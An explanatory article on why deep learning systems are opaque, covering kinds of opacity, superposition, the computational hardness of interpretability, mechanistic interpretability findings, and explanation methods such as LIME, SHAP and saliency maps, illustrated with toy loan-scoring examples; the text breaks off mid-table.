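# Why the decisions of deep learning systems are opaque, and what changes when one company controls the system

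## Two kinds of opacity: what cannot be read and what is not shown

A computer system is opaque, or a "black box", to people who can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how one leads to the other. Deep learning systems, the kind of artificial intelligence behind chatbots and image recognition, can be opaque for two separate reasons. First, nobody, including the developers, can yet fully read the computation that such a system has learned. Second, the company that runs the system may choose not to share what is known about it. Because the first is a limit of current science and the second is a company's decision, fixing one may not fix the other.

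### Weights, activations and access

A deep network is a function built from many layers of simple units. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each number by its own weight, adds up the results and applies a simple rule, such as passing on the sum if it is above zero and passing on zero otherwise. The weights, also called parameters, stay the same from one input to the next. The numbers that the units pass on are called activations, and they change with every input.

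A program sets the network's weights through training, usually starting from random values. It feeds in an example with a known right answer (a past loan, say, and whether the borrower repaid it), measures how far the network's output was from that answer, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It then repeats this with more examples, often many millions. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, points out that developers choose the type of network, the learning procedure and the training data, but not the weights' final values, and in that sense they do not wholly determine how the network solves the problem. Zednik also counts this as the great strength of the method, because training can find solutions too subtle for a person to design.

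The finished network is a file of numbers. Whoever holds the file has white-box access, which means they can watch the activations, alter a weight and run the network again. Many organisations that use such models never hold the file. A bank, for example, may send an applicant's details to another company's computers and receive a score back. Here the company is the platform and the bank is the deployer. The bank has query access, which means it can only send inputs and see outputs. The applicant usually has just one input and one output.

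### One applicant, two models

A bank might score loan applicants on a card with four lines and lend to anyone who reaches 10 points. One applicant earns $40,000 a year, has spent two years in the same job, has missed one payment and spends 30% of income on existing debts.

| Line on the card | Applicant | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points for each $10,000 of yearly income | $40,000 | +40 |
| 5 points for each year in the current job | 2 years | +10 |
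| Minus 20 points for each missed payment | 1 | −20 |
| Minus 1 point for each percent of income that goes to debts | 30% | −30 |
| **Total** | | **0** |

The bank refuses the loan. The applicant can redo the sum on paper and check each entry. Perhaps the missed payment belongs to somebody else with the same name, in which case the total should have been 20 and the bank should have lent. The applicant can also accept the facts and dispute the card's scoring, arguing that 20 points is too harsh a penalty for one late bill. Both arguments are possible because a person gave each number on the card a meaning.

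A small network with three units in its middle layer can take the same four facts as input. Income enters as 4 (tens of thousands of dollars) and debt as 3 (tenths of income). The weights are made up for this example, but a trained network's weights look much the same.

| | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on income (4) | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.5 |
| Weight on years in job (2) | 0.4 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
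| Weight on missed payments (1) | −0.9 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Weight on debt (3) | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Constant | 0.2 | 0.6 | −2.5 |
| Sum | 1.0 | 1.6 | −0.6 |
| Activation passed on | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Weight towards the final score | 1.1 | −0.9 | 0.7 |

With a last constant of 0.1, the final score is (1.1 × 1.0) − (0.9 × 1.6) + (0.7 × 0) + 0.1 = −0.24. The bank lends if the score is zero or above, so it refuses again.

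Nothing in this network is secret, since all 19 of its numbers are in the table or the sentence below it. But no single number shows how much a missed payment or a steady job affects the score. For this applicant, one more year in the job would lower the score by 0.19. For someone with the same record and an income of $80,000, it would raise the score by 0.30, because at that income unit B passes on nothing and unit C starts to contribute. Nobody at the bank chose this difference, and it does not correspond to any policy that someone could defend or attack.

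With 19 numbers, a patient person could still chart everything the network does in an afternoon. Large language models have billions.

### Burrell's three forms

The standard division of the subject comes from Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"*. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) summarises Burrell's three forms of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states; technical illiteracy, the gap between people who write code and people who do not; and the opacity that machine learning produces at scale, where the learned computation does not match the way human beings reason. Burrell separated them because different forms need different interventions, and choosing the right one requires knowing which form is causing the harm.

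The imaginary bank provides an example of each. If it keeps the four-line card in a locked drawer, secrecy is the applicant's only obstacle, since a schoolchild could follow the card. If it publishes the card only as program code, an applicant who has never programmed cannot understand it, although any programmer could explain it in a minute. If it publishes the weights of a large network, even the programmer cannot explain how the network reaches its decisions.

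A remedy for one form of opacity therefore does little for the others. Disclosure is the remedy people most often ask for. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022), a study of what victims of AI systems would have to prove in court, considers experts who have the source code, architecture, trained parameters and all the data. Even these experts, and the system's own creators, find it difficult or impossible to understand how these combine into a decision. Education does not provide access either, because a bank's trained engineers still cannot inspect weights that sit on a platform's machines. And if researchers learned to translate any network into plain English, the platform could still withhold the translation for commercial or other reasons.

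Later papers categorize opacity differently but keep this distinction. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) separates "shallow" opacity, which comes from power structures, from "standard" opacity, which comes from the processing method. It adds "deep" opacity, which concerns what information the data contain and how well conclusions hold up under new methods or additional data. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) calls opacity "accidental" when it comes from secrecy, thin documentation or poor design, and "per se" when it comes from the model's own complexity, as in a network that marks abnormalities on chest X-rays by a logic its developers cannot interpret. It argues that institutions should reduce accidental opacity and learn to manage per se opacity rather than try to eliminate it.

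That advice depends on how permanent the unreadable part is. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A system is opaque in practice when a person could understand it but lacks the training or the time. Even a competent person may run out of time, because a model may have too many connections for anyone to review, or its makers may replace it within weeks, before a review could finish. A system is opaque in principle when no human, whether user or developer, can understand it. Wood and Rebera hold that nearly all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways.

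"In principle" is a strong phrase for some of the causes they list. Two of these, that the underlying mathematics may not yet be known and that people cannot fully identify what a system's layers mean, describe the state of knowledge at a given date. Zednik, discussing a similar notion from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, notes that the impossibility is practical and depends on a person's time, money and computing power, so better methods of analysis can reduce it. This reading is more careful, since a network's owner can print out every step of its arithmetic but lacks a way to make sense of it.

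### The van that steered by the grass

An early case shows that a network can be unreadable even when nothing is secret and the person examining it has technical training. Around 1991 Dean Pomerleau, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, built a network that steered a converted Chevrolet van from camera images. It was tiny by present standards. In *ALVINN*, a lecture named after the system, Waibel counts 3,994 weights for a version with a 30-by-32-point image, four middle units and 30 possible steering directions. The network trained for about four minutes on camera images and a human driver's steering, then steered the van itself at speeds of up to 55 miles per hour.

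Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (2016) describes what happened next and identifies the vehicle as a Humvee. It suddenly swerved as it approached a bridge, and Pomerleau avoided a crash only by grabbing the wheel. He had written the software, chosen the training drives and sat in the vehicle, but he still did not know why it had swerved. He learned the reason only after extensive tests of the network's responses to different images. The network had been using the roadside grass to judge the road's direction, and the grass stopped at the bridge.

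Pomerleau's thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), explains how training had produced such a rule. Each network trained on less than two miles of road, and on one highway stretch the left edge of the picture always showed grass. The further left the vehicle drifted, the larger the patch of grass in the upper corner, and the more the driver steered right. The patch was therefore an excellent predictor of the correct steering, and training gave large weights to the points in that corner and little weight to the middle and bottom of the image. On 32 test images with a guardrail in place of the grass, the average steering error more than doubled. Pomerleau wrote that the network, left to itself on that stretch, would have driven off the road.

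The thesis gives a more hopeful account than the magazine of looking inside a network. Pomerleau drew the weights as pictures that clearly showed the heavy reliance on the corners, and wrote that neural networks "are not just black boxes". But in the thesis too, the pictures explain a failure that had already been observed. They were less useful for a network that Pomerleau had trained on a road without left turns, because its picture gave little sign that anything was wrong. The fault became obvious only when Pomerleau presented images of the road at every position and angle and recorded the network's response to each. That kind of test works when an input has a few properties that a tester can vary smoothly, and Pomerleau warned that such properties might be harder to find in other tasks, such as recognising speech or handwriting.

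Developers today are in a similar position with far larger models. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, found that it is often hard, "even for developers", to predict how and why general-purpose models behave as they do.

### Four people who ask why

Zednik builds on a definition by Humphreys, under which a system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", meaning the steps or states that would explain its output. Which elements are relevant depends on what the person has to do. Pomerleau, who wanted to repair a network, needed to know different things from a passenger deciding whether to get in the vehicle. Zednik applies this idea to a system that rates loan applicants, and four of the people around such a system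 matter most here.

The applicant asks why the bank said no and what would change the answer. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) interviewed 20 designers about the questions users ask of AI systems and gathered more than 50. Two of its nine categories of questions were why the result was not a different one and how to get a different one. *Information That Matters* (2024), which studied people affected by automated decisions, also discusses the relevance of information about intention. The bank would have to explain why it uses the system at all, because the model's weights don't contain that information.

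A deployer has to decide whether to act on a particular output. A loan officer, for example, has to know that a score of 0.794 means high risk and judge whether that score makes sense for the case at hand, with little time to do so. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) observes that such an officer needs a brief explanation, whereas a person who contests a decision afterwards can study the details.

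An auditor wants to know how the system treats people in general. In Zednik's example, the examiner must find out whether the system has learned to associate a foreign place of birth with high risk, and one applicant's file will seldom settle that. *Meaningful XAI* calls an account of a single output a "local" explanation and an account of the whole system a "global" one. The applicant mostly needs a local explanation, and the auditor needs a global one. "You would have got the loan without the missed payment" may be all that an applicant needs, but it is nearly useless to someone looking for discrimination. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) also notes that regulators and auditors may require a degree of formality that conflicts with the simplicity other people want.

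The developer asks what inside the network produced the output and what to alter so that it comes out differently next time.

These people face different obstacles. An applicant who deals with a bank that rents its model from a platform may meet all three of Burrell's forms of opacity at once. The bank can hire experts but cannot see the weights. An auditor's obstacles depend on how much access the platform grants. The platform's developers have both the expertise and the weights, so they face only the mismatch between the learned computation and human reasoning. Knowing every weight does not remove this mismatch because, as Zednik points out, deep networks often represent abstract properties of the world that do not map neatly onto individual weights. A network can also store many such properties in the same units, which is called superposition.

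## Why developers cannot read the network they trained

Even developers who hold every weight cannot say in full why a deep network produced a given output. The reasons begin with training itself.

### Training leaves no design to consult

In ordinary software, a programmer chose each step, and a colleague can usually find the line responsible for a fault and ask what it was for. Training does not produce steps that someone chose and can explain. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Nothing in the training procedure favours a solution that a person could follow.

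The weights also have no fixed meanings that a developer could look up. If a developer doubles unit A's four incoming weights and its constant in the three-unit loan network, and halves its weight towards the final score from 1.1 to 0.55, every applicant still gets exactly the same score. A weight of 0.6 on income therefore means little until someone has traced what the rest of the network does with the unit's output.

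### Concepts spread over many units

Some units in a network come close to standing for one concept, but a network can also represent a concept as a pattern over many units, which makes it much harder to read. Researchers call this a distributed representation, an idea that Barez and colleagues trace to work by Geoffrey Hinton in 1986.

Two units are enough to show the difficulty. Suppose a language model uses them to track whether a text is in French and whether it is a legal text. The model would be easy to read if one unit rose for French and the other for law. But French might instead add 0.7 to both units, while law subtracts 0.7 from unit 1 and adds 0.7 to unit 2. (Activations can be negative in some parts of a network.) A French contract then gives 0 on unit 1 and 1.4 on unit 2, so someone who watches only unit 1 sees no sign of either feature. Both can still be recovered, because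 the sum of the two activations depends only on French and the difference between them depends only on law. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a rotation of this kind to show that units can look mixed while the features stay perfectly separate.

A layer's activations can be treated as coordinates. Two units give a point on a flat sheet, three give a point in a room, and d units give a point in a space of d dimensions. A feature is then a direction in that space. To measure how strongly it is present, one takes the dot product, multiplying each activation by the matching coordinate of the direction and adding up the results. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites a well-known example from systems that turn words into lists of numbers. The numbers for "king", minus those for "man", plus those for "woman", come out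 close to those for "queen".

Larger parts of a network can share work in the same way, including a language model's attention heads, which carry information from one word's position to another's. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) separated the computations in a small language model and found that those in the attention layers typically ran across several heads. A developer who examined one head at a time would usually see only part of a computation.

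### Units with several meanings

A single unit can also respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic, and Elhage and colleagues report that units with one clear meaning seem rare in large language models. If a unit in a lender's network became more active for both missed payments and a certain postcode, an inspector could not tell from its activation alone which of the two had lowered an applicant's score.

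A single unit can come to represent several features through rotation or by chance. Shi and colleagues describe experiments in which the random starting weights led several features to share a unit, although the layer had enough units for each to have its own. The explanation that has attracted the most attention is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions.

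### How a layer holds more features than dimensions

Two directions are orthogonal when they are at a right angle, so their dot product is zero. If two features lie along orthogonal directions, reading one picks up nothing from the other. A space of d dimensions has room for at most d directions that are all orthogonal to one another. Any further direction is a combination of those d, so it overlaps with at least one of them.

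The limit is far higher in a wide layer if the directions may be slightly off a right angle. We can choose each direction by flipping a coin to set each of its d coordinates to plus or minus 1/√d. The dot product of two such directions is the average of d random pluses and minuses, which is nearly always close to zero when the layer is wide. The chance that it differs from zero by more than ε is at most 2e^(−dε²/2). N directions form fewer than N²/2 pairs, so the chance that any pair's dot product differs from zero by more than ε is below N²e^(−dε²/2). If N is at most e^(dε²/4), that chance is less than 1, so some set of N directions must exist in which every pair has a dot product within ε of zero.

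For a layer 10,000 units wide and an allowed overlap of 0.1, this gives e^25 (about 72 billion) directions, each within six degrees of a right angle to every other. Doubling the width squares that number.

This causes interference, because every active feature also looks like a faint trace of others. To test when networks would store features this way despite the interference, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features, some more important than others, into two dimensions and then reconstruct all five. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important at a right angle and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

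A regular pentagon shows why rarity matters. Suppose the five features are French, dogs, tax, music and weather, and their directions point to the pentagon's corners, 72 degrees apart. The next layer reads a feature by taking the dot product with its direction, subtracting 0.309 and setting any negative result to zero. 0.309 is the cosine of 72 degrees, which is how much each feature leaks into its neighbours.

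| Feature | Direction | French alone: dot product | French alone: reading | French and tax: dot product | French and tax: reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0° | 1.000 | 0.691 | 0.191 | 0 |
| Dogs | 72° | 0.309 | 0 | 0.618 | 0.309 |
| Tax | 144° | −0.809 | 0 | 0.191 | 0 |
| Music | 216° | −0.809 | 0 | −0.500 | 0 |
| Weather | 288° | 0.309 | 0 | −0.500 | 0 |

When French is the only feature present, the reading is correct. It is weaker than the original 1, but a later weight can scale it back up. For a French text about tax, the reading is badly wrong. The directions for French and tax are 144 degrees apart and largely cancel, so both features are lost, and what remains points in the direction for dogs, which the text never mentions.

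Of the ten possible pairs of features, the five neighbouring pairs give correct readings and the other five give wrong ones. French and dogs, for example, are neighbours, so both would read exactly 1. If each feature occurs in 1% of texts, independently of the rest, this layer misreads a pair in only about one text in 2,000. But if each occurs in half of all texts, about four texts in five contain at least two features, and the scheme is useless. When all five are active at equal strength, their directions cancel completely, and no method of reading could distinguish that text from one with none of the features.

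The pentagon is easy to decode because its five directions are known. Nobody knows the directions in a trained network, or even how many there are, so researchers have to estimate them with tools such as sparse autoencoders. A simple test can also miss a feature that the network represents. Shi and colleagues describe a case where two rare features share one dimension, one pushing the activation up and the other pushing it down. The network's own method, which cuts off negative values, recovers both features almost perfectly. The best weighted sum explains only half of each feature's variation, so an inspector who relied on a weighted sum might wrongly conclude that the network barely represented either feature.

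Elhage and colleagues wrote that it is "very unclear" how far their findings carry over from toy networks to real ones. Rotation and chance also produce mixed units, so finding one in a commercial model does not prove that superposition caused it.

### Effects that depend on one another

Even a developer who could name every feature would have to work out how the features combine. In the loan network, an extra year in the job had opposite effects on two applicants because different units were on (passing on a value above zero) for each. Once it is fixed which units are on, the network reduces to an ordinary points card, but the set of units that are on, and therefore the card, depends on the applicant.

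| | Income $40,000 (units A and B on) | Income $80,000 (units A and C on) |
|---|---|---|
| Each $10,000 of income | +1.20 | +1.01 |
| Each year in the job | −0.19 | +0.30 |
| Each missed payment | −1.71 | −1.41 |
| Each tenth of income that goes to debts | −0.91 | −0.34 |
| Constant | −0.22 | −1.43 |

Three units can be on or off in eight combinations, so this network holds at most eight cards. A network with 300 units could hold up to 2^300 cards, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Many of those combinations can never occur, but the rest are still too many for anyone to read.

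Interactions also mislead people who study a network by removing parts. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example with two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1, and six parts. The final output is 1 when an odd number of the parts are 1. Part 1 copies y, and parts 2 and 3 both copy x. Parts 4 and 5 are both 1 when exactly one input is 1, and part 6 is always 0. Each identical pair cancels out, so the output always equals y.

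If we keep only parts 1, 2 and 3, the output is still right. Removing any one of the three makes it wrong, which suggests that all three are essential. But if we remove both 2 and 3, part 1 alone gives the right output. Parts 2 and 4 also give the right output without part 1. These two explanations share no parts, yet both reproduce the output perfectly, so we can't choose between them by checking outputs.

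Bushnaq and colleagues write that earlier research found substantial structure in what networks represent, but made little progress on how the weights and the on-off rule compute with it.

### How hard it is to find the smallest explanation

Computer scientists have asked whether a fast enough program could explain the decisions instead. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) studied models that take yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no decision. One of their questions was about the smallest set of inputs that fixes the decision, whatever the values of the other inputs.

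With a points card, it is easy to find which answers are enough to guarantee a decision. Suppose a lender gives 5 points for owning a home, 4 for a steady job, 3 for savings and 2 for a guarantor, and lends to anyone who scores at least 7. An applicant answers yes to all four. No single answer is enough, but home and job together make 9, so they guarantee the loan whatever the other two answers are. A program can find them by sorting the answers by points and adding from the highest until the total reaches 7, which is quick even for a card with a thousand questions.

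Sorting fails for a multilayer network, because an answer that helps in one combination may hurt in another. The obvious alternative is to try everything. With 40 inputs there are about a trillion possible sets, and to check a single set of ten, a program may have to run through a billion ways of filling in the other thirty. Barceló and colleagues proved that no method avoids this kind of growth in every case, assuming, as nearly all computer scientists do, that P differs from NP. (P contains the problems that a program can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of their size. NP contains those where a program can at least check a proposed solution that quickly.)

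| Question about one decision | Points card (linear model) | Decision tree | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change of inputs that flips it? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Does this set of inputs fix it? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set that fixes it? | Fast | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the missing inputs lead to a yes? | #P-complete | Fast | #P-complete |

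A problem is "complete" for a class if it is as hard as any problem in that class. Flipping a decision is NP-complete for a network, but one run of the network can check any proposed change. A claim that certain inputs fix the decision can't be checked so quickly, because one exception among a billion cases would refute it. Finding the smallest such set of inputs combines both difficulties, which puts it in the still harder class Σ₂ᵖ. Depth seems to add to the difficulty. Barceló and colleagues showed that, under a further unproved assumption and for networks whose weights have a limited number of digits, the smallest-change question is harder for networks of 36 layers than for networks of 6.

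These results concern inputs, but developers more often look for a circuit, a small part of the network that produces a given behaviour by itself. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved that finding one within a size limit is NP-complete when the circuit has to match the network on a single input, and Σ₂ᵖ-complete when it has to match on all of them. The problem remains hard for shallow networks, and also when approximate answers with a guaranteed margin of error are allowed. Adolfi and colleagues found that it is easier to find a circuit that works, together with at least one unit whose removal breaks it. Popular search programs, which delete one component at a time, are well suited to finding these weaker circuits. That may explain why their circuits often contain superfluous parts, or match the network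 on the tested inputs and fail on others.

These worst-case proofs show that some networks cannot be read by any fast method, but the networks that training produces may be easier to read. Adolfi and colleagues allow for this possibility, though they think the evidence so far is against it. They also point out that the single-input circuit problem can be translated into the satisfiability problem, which is also NP-complete but for which programs often work reasonably well in practice. Hadad and colleagues have already used verification software to find circuits in standard vision networks and to prove that each circuit agrees with the full network over a range of inputs.

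The table shows that "hard to compute" is not the same as "hard to understand". Most people consider a decision tree readable, yet one of the four questions is NP-complete for it. The same question is easy to compute for a points card with 10,000 lines, which nobody could keep in mind. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this difference and do not offer their measure as the definitive notion of interpretability.

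### The structure that researchers have found

Over decades of looking inside neural networks, researchers have found a good deal of structure, which suggests that the networks are not arbitrary tangles. Elhage and colleagues list units in image networks that detect curves, and similar units that recur in separately trained networks. Barez and colleagues recount how researchers inspecting language networks in 2015 and 2016 found units that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length, although nobody had trained the networks to develop such units.

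Some findings explain whole procedures that a network carries out. Given "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom handed the bag to", a language model should continue with "Anna". *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes the circuit that researchers found for this task. Some attention heads detect the repeated name, others suppress it, and others copy the remaining name to the output. Another kind of circuit, built from induction heads, continues patterns, so if B followed A earlier in a text, the model predicts B after the next A. On this evidence, the paper concludes that networks "are not arbitrary black boxes".

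The most demanding test of an interpretation of a network is to use it to change the network. Bushnaq and colleagues divided a language model's weights into parts, most of which they could interpret. They then rewrote the part involved in predicting emotions by hand, and the change had the effect they intended. The model was tiny compared with commercial systems, with 67 million weights in four layers.

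Progress also depends on labour. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, note that programs can now locate circuits automatically, but explaining what each component does is still slow work. They tested AI agents on this work, using 84 partly artificial circuits with known answers. The agents produced useful explanations, though none of the four underlying models was best throughout. The method also worked in a case study of an arithmetic circuit in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary model with eight billion weights. If such agents improve as quickly as AI has in other fields, the shortage of labour may be the shortest-lived of the obstacles.

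### A permanent property or an unsolved problem

Wood and Rebera, who call nearly all systems trained on large datasets opaque in principle, would presumably expect such work to reach a limit. The complexity results do not establish that limit, since they concern exact answers in the worst case. A better argument for a permanent limit is that the obstacle is conceptual. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* that researchers who look inside a language model have to impose simplifications to make sense of it, and that the concepts they introduce this way can be mistaken for the model's own.

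An imaginary clinic has two tools for deciding which patients with chest pain need a heart specialist the same day. One is a scorecard with four entries, including a point for a raised level of troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. When a patient's troponin result comes back raised, the nurse changes that entry, and the score goes from 1.5 to 2.5, above the threshold of 2 for a same-day referral. The other tool is a chatbot. When a doctor asks whether a normal troponin result would change its advice, it replies that this depends on the overall picture. Staff can use the card's entries to predict and dispute its decisions because those entries are the rule it follows, but they can't use the chatbot's fluent reasons in the same way.

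This is a convincing description of using a chatbot at work, but a weaker argument that nobody can ever understand the network underneath. Similar units turn up in separately trained networks, and hand-made edits can have their intended effect, which would be odd if researchers had merely projected their own concepts onto the weights. Still, a successful edit shows only that a part matters in roughly the expected way, and the label on that part may be incomplete. Some features may also have no human name. Elhage and colleagues mention AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and might rely on chemical structures that no chemist has yet described. People could perhaps learn such concepts, as they have learned others from science, but nobody has proved that every feature is learnable or that a complete account would be short enough to read.

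The opacity of these networks therefore looks more like an unsolved research problem than a permanent property, although nobody knows how much of the problem can be solved. Barez and colleagues describe research programmes with different aims, including "ambitious" interpretability, which seeks a complete account of how a network works, and "pragmatic" interpretability, which accepts partial knowledge that helps with a specific safety task.

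## Explaining one decision by scoring its inputs

A bank can ask which of an applicant's details led its network to refuse the application, even if nobody understands the whole network. Most methods for answering this produce an attribution, a score for how much each input variable contributed to one output.

The scores depend heavily on how a method frames the question, which is easiest to see with a model whose rule is fully known. Suppose a lender's model uses two facts and refuses a loan only when the applicant has a low income and has recently moved house. It outputs 1 for a refusal and 0 for a loan.

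| | Has not moved | Has recently moved |
|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 0 | 0 |
| Low income | 0 | 1 |

The model rejects an applicant who has a low income and recently moved. Its entire logic fits in a four-cell table, yet the standard methods give several different explanations for the rejection.

### A points card for one applicant

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, approximates a complicated model with a simple points card that only has to match the model on records similar to one applicant's. It needs the applicant's record and query access to the model. The program makes many altered copies of the record, sends each one to the model and notes the output. It then looks for the card that best reproduces those outputs, giving the most weight to the copies most like the original, and uses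 the points on that card as the explanation.

The example has only four possible records. If a record's weight halves with each fact that differs from the applicant's, the best card starts at −0.44 and adds 0.67 for a low income and 0.67 for a recent move. The applicant's total is about 0.9, close to the model's output of 1. For someone with a low income who hasn't moved, the card gives about 0.2 where the model gives 0, because no card of this form can reproduce an "and" exactly. If all four records count equally, the two scores drop from 0.67 to 0.5, because the user has changed the meaning of "near" while the model has stayed the same.

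### Sharing out the difference

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, compares the applicant with a reference, which can be one other applicant or the average over a whole group. It borrows a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among the players of a game. The program starts from the reference record, swaps in the applicant's own details one at a time and notes how much each swap changes the output. The order of the swaps can matter, so it averages over every possible order. For input i out of d inputs, the score is

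φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S is a set of inputs that the program has already swapped in, and the sum covers every such set that excludes i. The term v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S come from the applicant and the rest come from the reference. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

If the reference applicant has a higher income and hasn't moved recently, the scores depend on averaging two orders of swapping in the applicant's details. Swapping income first leaves the output at 0, and swapping the move then changes it to 1. In the other order, the output changes only when income is swapped, so each input scores 0.5 on average. If the reference applicant has a low income but hasn't moved, swapping income changes nothing, so the move scores 1 and income scores 0. These scores are reversed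 if the reference applicant has a higher income but has recently moved. Sarpong and Commey (2026) work through the same pattern in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that each answer is valid for its own comparison. The first comparison explains to the applicant why a better-off, settled person got the loan, and the second explains why other people on low incomes did.

Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that meets four conditions: the scores add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the reference output, inputs with identical effects get equal scores, an input that never changes the output gets zero, and the scores for two models added together are the sums of their separate scores. This uniqueness is a large part of SHAP's appeal, but the proof applies only after someone has defined v. The usual definition fills in missing details from the reference,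 even when the resulting person could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. Another averages over real applicants who share the details already swapped in. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two definitions agree only when the inputs are independent, and income, age and job history never are.

Each added input doubles the number of sets, so exact calculation is generally impractical beyond about 20 inputs. KernelSHAP, a faster version, samples some of the sets and fits a points card, much as LIME does. Unlike LIME, it requires the card to match the model exactly for both the reference and the applicant. In the example, the card must start at 0 and reach 1, so each fact again gets 0.5. Like LIME, KernelSHAP needs only query access, so a bank could run it on a platform's model.

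### Gradients and the pictures they make

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one input changes very slightly. To calculate it, a program works backwards from the output through the weights, which normally requires white-box access. The points card for the $40,000 applicant in the three-unit loan network listed one gradient for each input. In the two-fact example, a model that multiplies the facts has a gradient of 1 for each, because undoing either one removes the refusal.

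For an image, the method produces one number per pixel, and a program can display these numbers as a heat map called a saliency map. A doctor might use one to check whether a network that reads X-rays responds to the lung or to a label in the corner. Several methods refine the basic map. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a reference image, often black, to the real one. Grad-CAM uses a late layer of the network and marks broad regions. Guided Backpropagation discards negative gradients as it works backward through the network.

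In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether these maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers, starting at the output and moving back layer by layer, and redrew the maps at each stage. A map that reflects the network's learning should look completely different once all the weights are random. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change, but those from Guided Backpropagation, and from its combination with Grad-CAM, stayed the same on every network and dataset in the test. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines without any training.

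The Integrated Gradients map of a bird still showed the bird after several stages, but its pattern of positive and negative scores lost all relation to the original almost immediately. Anyone who judged the map by eye would probably have accepted it.

Later work made the test look less decisive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the right answer, and Guided Backpropagation passed the test on these. In a picture of a single object, a map may highlight the object whatever the network's weights are. *Playing the network backward* (2026) still applies the randomisation test to new methods but leaves out one common measure of similarity, because structure in the input image alone can keep such scores high. The 2018 results are still a good reason not to trust a map just because it looks sensible, but they are weaker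 evidence that any particular method ignores the network.

A different test compares maps with regions that experts have marked. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) applied five methods to 11 image networks with between 7 million and 303 million weights. For example, if the expert's region covered 700 pixels, they took the map's 700 highest-scoring pixels and measured what share fell inside that region.

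| Images | Average share of image inside the marked region | Range of scores across networks and methods |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, COVID-19 and other infections | 18.1% | 0.20 to 0.38 |
| Photographs of pets | 29.7% | 0.29 to 0.46 |
| Chest X-rays, collapsed lung | 1.4% | 0.01 to 0.03 |

Random pixels would score about the same as the region's share of the image, so even the better results are only moderately above chance. For collapsed lungs, the maps scored close to chance, even though the best networks ranked a sick patient above a healthy one 87% of the time. Larger networks did not reliably give better maps. Cedro and Chlebus caution that small errors lower the score heavily when the regions are so tiny, and suggest that the networks may have relied on something outside the marked area. If so, the maps could be accurate, and the networks could be using the wrong part of the image.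 The test can't show whether the map or the network is at fault, and a doctor can't tell from a single map either.

### What would have changed the decision

To produce a counterfactual explanation, the program searches, usually by querying the model, for a record that is similar to the applicant's but gets a different decision. Instead of scores, it outputs a sentence such as "you would have got the loan with a higher income". In the two-fact example, that sentence is true, and so is "you would have got the loan if you had not moved".

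The three-unit loan network offers more choice. For the applicant it refused, any one of these changes would have reversed the decision:

- an income of $42,000 instead of $40,000
- no missed payment
- debts at 27% of income instead of 30%
- six months in the job instead of two years

The income figure gives the applicant something to aim for. The missed payment is in the past, so it helps only if the record is wrong. The last line is just as true of the model but absurd as advice. It might be the most useful of the four to an auditor, because it exposes a rule that nobody at the bank would defend. Somebody also has to choose how a program looking for the "closest" record compares $2,000 of income with a missed payment.

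Counterfactuals have an advantage over scores because an applicant can test them. Someone who returns with $42,000 and otherwise the same details should get the loan, provided the bank has not replaced the model. There is no comparable test for a statement that income contributed 0.5.

| Explanation of the same refusal | Low income | Recent move |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, all records count equally | 0.5 | 0.5 |
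| LIME, similar records count more | 0.67 | 0.67 |
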